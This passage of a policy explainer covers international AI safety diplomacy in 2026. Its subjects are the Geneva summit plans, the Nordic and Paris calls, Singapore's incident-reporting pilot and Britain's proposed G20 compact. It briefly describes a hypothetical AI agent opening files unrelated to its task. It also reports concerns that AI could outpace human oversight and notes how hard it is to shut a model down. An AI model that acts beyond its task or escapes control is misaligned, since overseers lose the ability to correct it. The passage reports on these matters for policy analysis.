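Switzerland has at least identified the problem. Albert Rösti, its communications minister, said in July 2026 that the country wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. It will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

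The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in August and set two priorities:

- using AI to drive innovation, prosperity and social progress;
- creating the conditions for people to develop and use AI reliably and responsibly.

Either priority is broad enough to cover almost any topic. Frontier safety fits under the second, but so do privacy and consumer protection. Rösti has also kept part of the Indian agenda. At the UN's July dialogue, he named the participation of developing countries as an issue Switzerland would stress in Geneva, La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Securing their attendance may be harder than putting the issue on the agenda. Alanoca and Okolo point to visas and hotel prices in one of the world's most expensive cities, and ask for real support for those who can't afford to come.

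The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit. It will accept sponsorship but says sponsors may not influence the strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) calls the budget rather modest by the standards of earlier summits.

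Switzerland has dropped the meeting of heads of state and government to save money, as Blick reported earlier in *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Rösti gave a different reason in September. He wanted ministers who deal with AI, along with representatives of past host countries, because this would allow "concrete" discussions, cash.ch reported in *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). The two explanations are compatible. Geneva is giving up one of the early summits' main strengths, their ability to engage leaders, though specialist ministers may well do more useful work than presidents reading speeches.

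Fabiola Gianotti has overall direction of the summit as the Federal Council's delegate. She is a physicist who directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help set the summit's themes, recruit senior participants and advance any initiatives that come out of it. CERN is a sensible background for the job, since its member states jointly fund and govern it. But the Swiss government alone appointed her, and Rösti's ministry leads the preparations.

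### The partnership with the United Arab Emirates

According to Swissinfo, President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. It is less certain how closely the two will work together. The Emirates announced that they would also co-host the 2027 summit, but Hickok and colleagues wrote in March that this remained unconfirmed. The organisation the Federal Council set out in August consists of Swiss ministries and a Swiss delegate.

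The partnership could still be important if it carries a declaration over from one summit to the next. Rösti told a business audience in September that he wanted a joint declaration in Geneva, which governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. France and India each started a new text with new priorities. If the Emirates take up the Swiss text, it will be the first document in the series that two successive hosts have planned to work on in turn. The arrangement is voluntary, though, and the Emirates could drop it if they found the draft inconvenient.

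Switzerland has also kept in touch with India, its predecessor as host. On 1 December, Indian and Swiss officials held a "Road to Geneva" roundtable in Bengaluru with researchers and technology experts, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*. They discussed shared computing resources, secure data exchange and energy-efficient data centres. These were India's subjects in February, so the continuity between the two hosts is in the access agenda.

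### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

In early autumn there was little sign that the Geneva summit would make frontier risk central again. In September, Rösti mainly wanted to promote Switzerland as a location for AI companies, and secondly to make progress in international cooperation. He wanted minimal regulation and preferred that companies write their own standards. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development, which he took as a good sign that the industry was building in some protection against risk, not as a reason for governments to do more.

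On 2 October, members from all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, called for the 2027 Geneva summit to concentrate on global AI risks. They argued that being a good host was not enough and that the government needed more resources and an explicit goal of verifiable results, as Swissinfo reported in *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) described growing political pressure on the minister in its headline.

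They put their demands into identical motions, which are formal instructions to the government. The motions would require the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. It would also have to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification, and strengthen Swiss technical infrastructure. In November the Federal Council said, without giving a reason, that it was willing to accept the motions, cash.ch reported in *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*.

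Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories filed a motion asking the Swiss government to use the summit to start a process towards a legally binding agreement on severe risks. The Federal Council shared part of the concern but opposed the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

The plans changed mostly in ambition. The dates, the motto and the preference for ministers have stayed the same, but the government has accepted in principle a much more specific goal than it had in August. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had become keener after initial hesitation and now spoke more boldly at events. He backed the cross-party motions, so he is not neutral, but the Federal Council's reply to them supports his account. He wants to go further and make Geneva the place where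 governments negotiate rules for critical AI systems, as they do for large banks in Basel.

The National Council has yet to vote on the motions, which bind the government only if the upper house adopts them too. Even then, Switzerland would only have to seek minimum standards, and any other government in Geneva could reject them. Swiss legislators who dislike the summit's agenda can ask their parliament to change it, but ministers from other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil, have to ask Switzerland.

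## Calls that other governments are asked to sign: the Nordic and Paris texts of 2026

Kenya took a position on frontier risk without waiting for Geneva. On 21 September 2026 its president, William Ruto, was among the first leaders to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the appeal from Norway and Finland. Seven weeks later President Macron published a second call and asked AI companies to sign it alongside governments.

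The sponsors of a call usually draft a text and recruit a first group of signatories in private, then publish it with those names underneath. Other leaders can sign later, but they have to accept the wording as it stands, because the sponsors would have to take any change back to everyone who has already signed. The sponsors then usually hold a meeting where supporters discuss what to do next.

### What the Nordic call asks for

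Støre recruited at least one leader, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message. Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada was in, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. A leader who answers that quickly is probably responding to the idea and the person who sent it more than to particular clauses.

The sponsors addressed their two-page text to companies, governments and the UN's member states. They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. Only governments can make such testing a legal duty, and none of the signatories promised to. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described the leaders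 as urging binding safety measures. This fairly describes what they want, but it goes beyond what they promised to do.

Under the call, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The wording on access probably made the call easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign, because demands for access had dominated the New Delhi summit.

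The call urges UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI models crossed "capability thresholds", meaning agreed levels of dangerous ability. That last role depends on governments agreeing on the thresholds, and they let work on them lapse after Seoul. "Explore" commits a signatory to very little, and "enable" leaves open whether the institution would inspect anything itself.

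The sponsors also left open where the proposed body would sit. Stubb told Politico that he favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options so that nobody would reject the plan merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports both remarks and adds that the sponsors did not ask anyone to stop or slow research. Carney has separately proposed a global "technological stability" body.

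Guterres welcomed the call on the day it appeared and repeated its request to member states almost word for word, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### From 20 states to 31

The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland has two names on it because its president and prime minister both signed. The sponsors' announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, but journalists reported other totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted Finland twice and reported 21 countries and the Commission. DCNews reported 22 states, one for every name.

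Eleven of the original 20 states were European, not counting Türkiye, and none was Latin American. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the 20.

By 28 October the leaders of 11 more countries, including Cyprus, France, Sierra Leone and Switzerland, had endorsed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. That brings the total to 31 states, or 32 endorsers with the Commission. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, also reporting on the events of 28 October, gave 21 original countries and nine later ones. Unlike a treaty, a call has no depositary, the official who keeps the authoritative list of parties, so readers have to rely on the sponsors' web page and press reports.

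The 31 states that have joined the call make up about a sixth of the UN's membership. That is slightly more than the 28 at Bletchley Park, though Bletchley had the United States and China. The 31 include the next two hosts in the AI summit series, the United Arab Emirates, which signed at the launch, and Switzerland, which joined later. Neither has to put the call's demands on its summit's agenda, but anyone who wants them discussed in Geneva will be asking a government that already supports the call.

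### The October meeting and Singapore's pilot

Støre and Stubb hosted an online leaders' meeting on 28 October to discuss cooperation on managing risks, trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. The Straits Times and CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* both put attendance at 22 countries and the European Commission. *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, says leaders from 31 countries took part, but that is probably a count of supporters, since 31 states had endorsed the call.

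Støre said afterwards that there had been consensus that governments could not ignore warnings about the risks. Experts from interested states would now look at ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The sponsors had arranged these talks among officials from some of the supporting states five weeks after asking UN members to explore an institution. They set no timetable for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

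Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more concrete proposal that interested countries run a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. They would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after testing the arrangement. His model was international aviation, where people report and study near misses as well as accidents.

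Information about the safety of frontier models currently comes mostly from their developers. Wong pointed out that governments, businesses and other organisations also use the models, and see harmless failures that existing rules may not require them to report. Suppose a tax office notices an AI agent trying to open files unrelated to its task, and a hospital in another country sees the same thing a week later. Neither has suffered any damage or has much reason to tell the other. If both reported it using the same categories, someone comparing the reports might recognise a fault in the model that each had taken for a local mishap.

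The plan's weakness is that users see only what an AI system did, while the developer usually holds the records that could explain why. Singapore and its partners can collect reports without any developer's permission, but they would need the developers' help to investigate them properly, and most of those developers are American.

Wong's approach is also in some tension with the Nordic call, which he signed. He advised against trying to create "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset", and wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the work, with voluntary participation. He can consistently support both, since the call asks UN members only to explore the idea of an institution. But his advice gives governments that prefer practical projects a respectable reason to postpone the institution.

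### What Macron's signatories promised

Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some of them by video link. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with the US Treasury secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, researchers and executives from seven AI companies. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that no official EU representative was on the list of participants.

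The Élysée published the text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Other signatories published it under different titles, including Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The titles make no legal difference. The text reports what "today's discussions" had shown, so French officials either wrote it very quickly or had most of it ready beforehand, as the foreign minister did with her dinner summary.

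Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would draw on the work of NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes. Evaluators would pay particular attention to loss of control and to misuse in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These priorities were much narrower than the agenda of Macron's 2025 summit. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and gather them in a public repository.

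The states that signed in Paris promised stronger early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers. This overlaps with the pilot that Singapore had proposed twelve days earlier, but Singapore did not sign in Paris.

Developers made the most specific promises. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, to strengthen internal oversight and to create ways to interrupt a model's operation. In return, policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

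The promise to interrupt a model is hard to keep. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the signatories did not work out how to stop a system that runs on many servers, or name an international authority that could order a company to do so. Some developers, including Mistral, also release models for anyone to download, and they cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers.

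*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth. CeSIA is right, because the text has no sanctions or binding deadlines. Still, some of the commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. A journalist can ask a company that signed for its entry in the repository, or for evidence that its shutdown mechanism works, and a company with no answer will be embarrassed.

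### Who signed in Paris, and who only attended

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Microsoft also signed. Diario Huarpe names Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack, among the companies backing the text. Google and Meta had not signed.

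Three of the eight visiting leaders, those of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, took part without signing. Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and mentioned his upcoming G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer exchanges between countries on risk assessment and cited the expertise of Japan's own institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

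A government with that view has reason to be wary of a "common framework" for evaluation. Takaichi may have had other reasons for not signing. The text was not hostile to Japan, since its list of earlier efforts starts with the Hiroshima process, which Japan began in the G7 in 2023. But her remarks suggest that a friendly government with a testing institute may want to share methods while keeping its own rules.

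### What the two calls duplicate

All six states that signed in Paris had already endorsed the Nordic call, five at its launch and France afterwards. As of 9 November, Macron had added the companies but no new states, and 25 of the Nordic call's 31 supporters had not signed his text.

| | Nordic call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| States | 20 on 21 September; 31 by 28 October | 6 on 9 November |
| Other signatories | European Commission | 10 AI companies and some civil society groups |
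| Testing | Before release, with independent evaluation | A common evaluation framework, with non-sensitive results made public |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Early warning and reporting, with a cooperation mechanism to be studied |
| Stopping a model | No provision | Developers establish ways to interrupt it |
| Liability | No provision | Governments clarify it |
| New institution | UN members explore one | No global regulator |

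Both the Nordic and Paris texts include independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. The French named the Nordic text among the efforts they were building on, along with the G7 meeting at Évian and the Security Council briefing in September, both of which France had run.

A second text is defensible because it had different signatories. Companies might have refused to sign a demand for mandatory testing, and many governments would have objected to companies signing a request to UN member states. But Canada, the Netherlands and the other four now belong to two overlapping efforts on incident reporting, and Singapore's pilot may become a third. If each group chooses its own categories, the reports won't be comparable, which was the problem Wong wanted to solve.

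### How much computing power the signatory states hold

Computing power gives a rough measure of how much of the frontier these governments could control directly. Neither the United States nor China has signed either text. Taking away their shares of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, on the UN panel's estimate, leaves the most that all the signatory states together can hold:

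100% − 75% − 15% = 10%

The real share must be lower, because the remaining 10% is spread over every other country, including those that have not signed, such as Britain and Japan in the case of the Paris Call. If the signatory states agreed to inspect, or even switch off, every large AI supercomputer on their territory, at least 90% of this computing power would be unaffected.

The calculation covers machines in certain countries, but a company can own machines in several, so the result does not show that the calls reach only a tenth of frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call and do much of their computing in the United States, so their promises cover models outside the signatory states. The panel's percentages are also approximate and leave out smaller machines.

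A government with a small share of the computers can still have bargaining power. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Other signatories have customers that AI companies want. Even a country with no supercomputer has reason enough to want a say, because it may still suffer an attack by an AI agent.

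### Turning a signature into a condition of sale

Macron has since reportedly suggested tying market access to the Paris Call's principles. Under such a rule, a company would have to meet certain standards before it could sell its models in a participating country, so Google and Meta could no longer avoid the commitments by not signing.

Such a rule would need legislation, and France could not easily introduce it alone because EU members share a single market and make many of its product rules together. Yet the EU had no official representative at Macron's meeting. Governments would also have to decide what counts as meeting the principles and who judges it. The Paris text was written as a political promise, so phrases such as "qualified" experts and "non-sensitive" results leave much open to legal dispute. The US government might well treat the rule as a trade barrier.

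Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Nordic call, arguing that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He said that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, and that companies can carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the US government to start by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and expected the threat of prison or fines in the billions to end irresponsible behaviour quickly, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

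Spielkamp's point is awkward for the European Commission, which signed the Nordic call and already enforces the EU's rules on the largest models. It applies less to Kenya or Singapore, whose courts would struggle to punish an executive in California. The Commission can also enforce its rules while seeking common standards, provided that officials don't use the search for standards as an excuse to delay enforcement.

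### Who controls each call

| Who decides? | Nordic call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Norway and Finland recruited the first group; leaders of other countries may join | France chose the participants; others may sign later |
| Agenda | Norway and Finland | France |
| Text | Norway and Finland led; later signatories accept it unchanged | France led; later signatories accept it unchanged |
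| Money and staff | Norway and Finland for the October meeting; no joint budget | France for the November meeting; no joint budget |
| Follow-up | The sponsors called the October meeting and passed the work to experts from interested states | Each signatory for its own promises, with a cooperation mechanism to be studied |
| Next host | No rule | No rule |

Opening a text to new signatories therefore gives them little control over its content. Macron could endorse the Nordic call on France's behalf but had no right to add a clause on shutdown mechanisms, so he had to publish his own text to include one.

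Norway and Finland have gone slightly further than France towards sharing control by inviting other governments' experts to take on the next stage. If those experts adopt Wong's idea of small groups leading separate projects, Kenya could help write the incident categories its officials would use. It still could not insist on a seat in a group, a vote on the result or another leaders' meeting.

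## Leading through an existing club: the G7 and Britain's plan for the G20

Kenya can't insist that the Nordic call's supporters meet again, but G7 and G20 leaders meet every year. The government chairing either group has a ready audience, but it also accepts limits that Britain did not face at Bletchley Park.

The country chairing the G7 or G20 takes on an existing membership but may invite guests. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies, with the EU also taking part, and the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The chair sets the year's priorities, and its officials run meetings of ministers and working groups. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the final declaration, and by custom every member has to accept the wording. Neither group has a permanent secretariat, so the chair's civil servants do most of the staff work, and the next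 chair decides how much of it to continue.

A determined chair can depart from these customs. Donald Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the G20 summit he was to host a year later. South Africa had just set aside the consensus rule at its own summit in Johannesburg, which the United States boycotted. The leaders who attended adopted a declaration over American objections, shortly after Argentina quit the negotiations, as Mohan (2025) reported in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*. The declaration's passages on AI called for "human-centered" systems and help for countries on the margins of the digital economy, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But a declaration on frontier safety without the United States would leave out the country where most of the relevant companies and computers are.

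### How the Hiroshima process faded from the G7's agenda

Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on how companies should develop advanced AI. Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct. Under the code, companies should assess and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and can't do, and share information about incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries with its own permanent staff, now runs a reporting framework in which companies describe how they apply the code.

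Canada chaired the G7 in 2025 and had other priorities. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the leaders mostly left the governance of leading AI models out of their discussions in Alberta. Their statement was about AI for prosperity, and its main initiatives aimed to speed up AI use by governments and small firms. G7 ministers discussed small firms again when they met in Montreal that December, according to *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*, a release from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT).

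The Canadians could give their time to something else without repealing the Hiroshima code. At Évian in June 2026, France brought AI executives to the leaders' lunch that Tanner and colleagues describe, but the leaders' texts apparently did not mention the Hiroshima process. French officials still cited it in the Paris Call five months later, so they had not turned against it. The United States chairs the G7 in 2027 and is unlikely to revive the process.

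The code has survived because the OECD's staff can collect reports whether or not the leaders discuss them. But without the leaders' attention, nobody is pressing to make the reports more demanding. Participation is still voluntary, and companies report on themselves.

The G20's record on AI looks steadier. At its 2019 summit, also under Japan, members adopted non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that each presidency had kept the language of cooperation and built on its predecessors' work. The subjects changed a good deal, with Italy concentrating on workers' rights, Indonesia on tourism and disaster response, and Brazil on biased hiring. Turobov is probably right that the principles lasted, but they required little of members, so chairs had no reason to drop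 them.

### The King's meeting in Scotland

Britain's bid for the 2027 G20 began in public with an event outside the G20. On 17 September 2026, King Charles opened a meeting at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity. Chan (2026) reported in *The king and AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia were sending senior people and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would join them. The palace wanted to "advance thinking" on principles that industry leaders, experts and wider society could support.

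The King called the pace of AI's development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked his guests how they might build international consensus on safety. According to Qazinform's *King Charles calls for international cooperation on AI safety* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that developers should hold back a product that is not safe enough. That approach would still leave developers to decide what is safe enough.

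According to newsit.gr's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), the palace kept the date secret until the last moment and published no full guest list, and the King did not plan to stay for the discussions. The reports name no foreign government among the participants, so the meeting was a conversation between British officials and mostly American companies, although its subject was international cooperation.

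Burnham treated the King's meeting as the start of his own plan. Five days later he told the UN General Assembly that, following the meeting, he would put AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, a British official later told Politico that the King himself had supplied much of the momentum for the AI events. The account also lists the King, Carney and Macron among the people who had impressed the importance of AI on Burnham.

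### The "honest broker" speech

In New York on 22 September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world. He described the country as America's closest ally, a friend of the EU, a partner of China, India and Brazil, and a member of the Security Council and the Commonwealth, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" that would give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare, as reported in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

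His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). This implies that national governments, not a new agency, would enforce whatever the G20 agrees.

When Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host the G20 in 2027, he named growth as the core mission. The government's announcement, *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, does not mention AI. Liz Kendall, technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had considered making AI central before Burnham arrived. Nobody outside Britain needed to approve the change of focus to AI.

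### Burnham's evidence and AISI's letter

Burnham named the plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He told the committee that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that Britain's cyber security agency had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

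He relied mainly on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) dates to 29 November. The institute wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones without people, "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but remained "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

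In the letter, the government's own specialists warn about what might happen and state their uncertainty plainly. A source told Politico that Burnham asked AISI to set out its gravest concerns in time for his appearance. His request doesn't make the concerns less genuine, but another government could reasonably ask for the evidence behind them before accepting a British text.

### The Manchester Compact

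Burnham wants the G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
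- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of the first three is already in the Nordic call or the Paris Call. The fourth is broader, and Burnham added it partly to avoid dwelling only on disaster. It might appeal to G20 members such as India and Brazil that want to benefit more from AI, but as worded it offers them no computing power, money or access to models.

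The four principles are so general that they leave most of the difficult decisions for later. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, said they needed a great deal of work, according to enikos.gr. Burnham's team had worked on them over the weekend before the hearing, which may explain why they needed so much work.

According to 10 Downing Street, AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. A technical standard specifies how to apply a principle so that different laboratories do it in the same way. For the third principle, it might specify how long before release an outside tester receives a model, whether the tester can switch off the model's safeguards, and how to report the results. Testers in Tokyo and London could then compare their findings.

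Some British officials plan to first seek agreement on standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, many of which are already under discussion or development. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, if at all, and the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had gone further in September, asking Burnham, Guterres and the head of the OECD for a multinational treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

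### What AISI gives Britain, and what it depends on

AISI is the strongest reason for other governments to listen to Britain. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to British government figures in minfin.com.ua's *Король Чарльз собрал лидеров ИИ в Британии* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits it with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". After AISI showed in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. AISI also coordinates the international network of similar institutes, as DSIT (2025) announced last December.

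But AISI can test only the models it receives. Anthropic withheld its latest model, according to reports cited in The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Politico reported in the same month that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to US systems, according to mitk.am's Armenian account (2026).

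In 2023, Britain's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill. Britain now seems to need the US government's permission as well. A G20 standard that guaranteed outside testers early access would help Britain more than almost any other member, but it would need the agreement of the US government, which restricted the access.

### Both great powers in one club

The Compact's other advantage is that the G20 includes the United States and China, which have an estimated 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An agreement that the whole G20 supported and carried out would therefore cover most frontier AI development.

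A group with that reach has to act by consensus. In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, the broadcaster Andrew Marr supports Burnham's aim but doubts that he can achieve it. Marr argues that control can't come from one country, that Trump is not interested, and that even with American support Burnham would still need China. Bletchley offers some encouragement because both powers signed a text there, but it was vague, and the details on testing were left to a smaller group.

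Manchester could end the same way, with a general Compact for everyone and detailed standards for those who want them. Some in London already seem to expect this. One senior figure told Politico that Britain should build something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could act without unanimity, but forming one would remove the main reason for using the G20.

### What the outgoing American presidency has left behind

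The United States used its own year chairing the G20 to secure a different text, the "Carolina Principles", which it presented at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. Under the principles, governments would regulate AI sector by sector and avoid setting up new AI regulators. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that a White House official had announced the push against new oversight bodies beforehand.

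Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said every G20 nation had endorsed the principles, and leaders are due to adopt them formally in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Trump had said he would exclude South Africa, so it is unclear whether Lutnick was counting it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, told reporters that China had signed, but he gave them no copy of the document, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.

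If Lutnick is right, Britain also accepted these principles, only weeks before Burnham announced his plan. The two texts are partly compatible. The Compact, as described so far, would not create a regulator, and the Carolina Principles favour closer cooperation between governments and companies in vetting new technology. British drafters could present AISI's standards as a form of such cooperation. Each duty they add would weaken that argument, and a requirement to let outsiders test models before release would also risk the delays that the Americans want governments to count as a drawback.

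The Americans have not set aside time for the plan in Miami, where the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate and no separate session on AI is expected. British officials intend to raise the four principles in private conversations instead. It is unclear whether any other G20 government has responded publicly to the Compact, though Burnham named it only recently. A Labour MP complained to Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

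Earlier positions suggest who might help. Australia, Canada, France, Germany and South Africa have signed the Nordic call. At Johannesburg, Modi proposed his own global AI compact, with human oversight and a strict ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also wanted systems that affect human life or security to be "auditable", which is close to Burnham's third principle. The United States became chair soon afterwards, and its Carolina Principles took a different approach.

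### Honest broker and closest ally

On the day of his UN speech, Burnham also announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI. British and American military offices will work together to deliver "capabilities that enhance deterrence" faster. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that their country is among those to be deterred.

The partnership may harm the plan less than it appears to. Britain was already a close American ally when China signed at Bletchley, and a broker's neutrality matters less than whether both sides see some use in the deal. Britain's reluctance to upset Washington is a bigger problem. Burnham's government wants more international cooperation but fears that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House, a person familiar with its thinking told Politico. That would help explain why Burnham took part in Macron's November meeting without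 signing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, worries that France, Canada and the EU will push Britain aside if they can.

### A year's wait

Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, although that is when he has asked leaders to agree them. Jonathan Black, a former G20 sherpa who helped prepare the Bletchley summit for Sunak, expects detailed talks only in 2027. Sherpas usually settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree at their first meeting, in December or January, and at another in March.

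The first of the two steps could go faster, because companies and testing institutes can start using AISI's standards as soon as they like them, without waiting for the leaders. But Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, said fully developed standards would take years. A company that finds a draft inconvenient can also wait to see whether the G20 adopts it.

### Who has no seat

The G20's members account for 85% of the world economy and two-thirds of its people, but they include only 19 of the UN's 193 member states in their own right. The EU speaks for another 24 and the African Union for another 53:

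193 − 19 − 24 − 53 = 97

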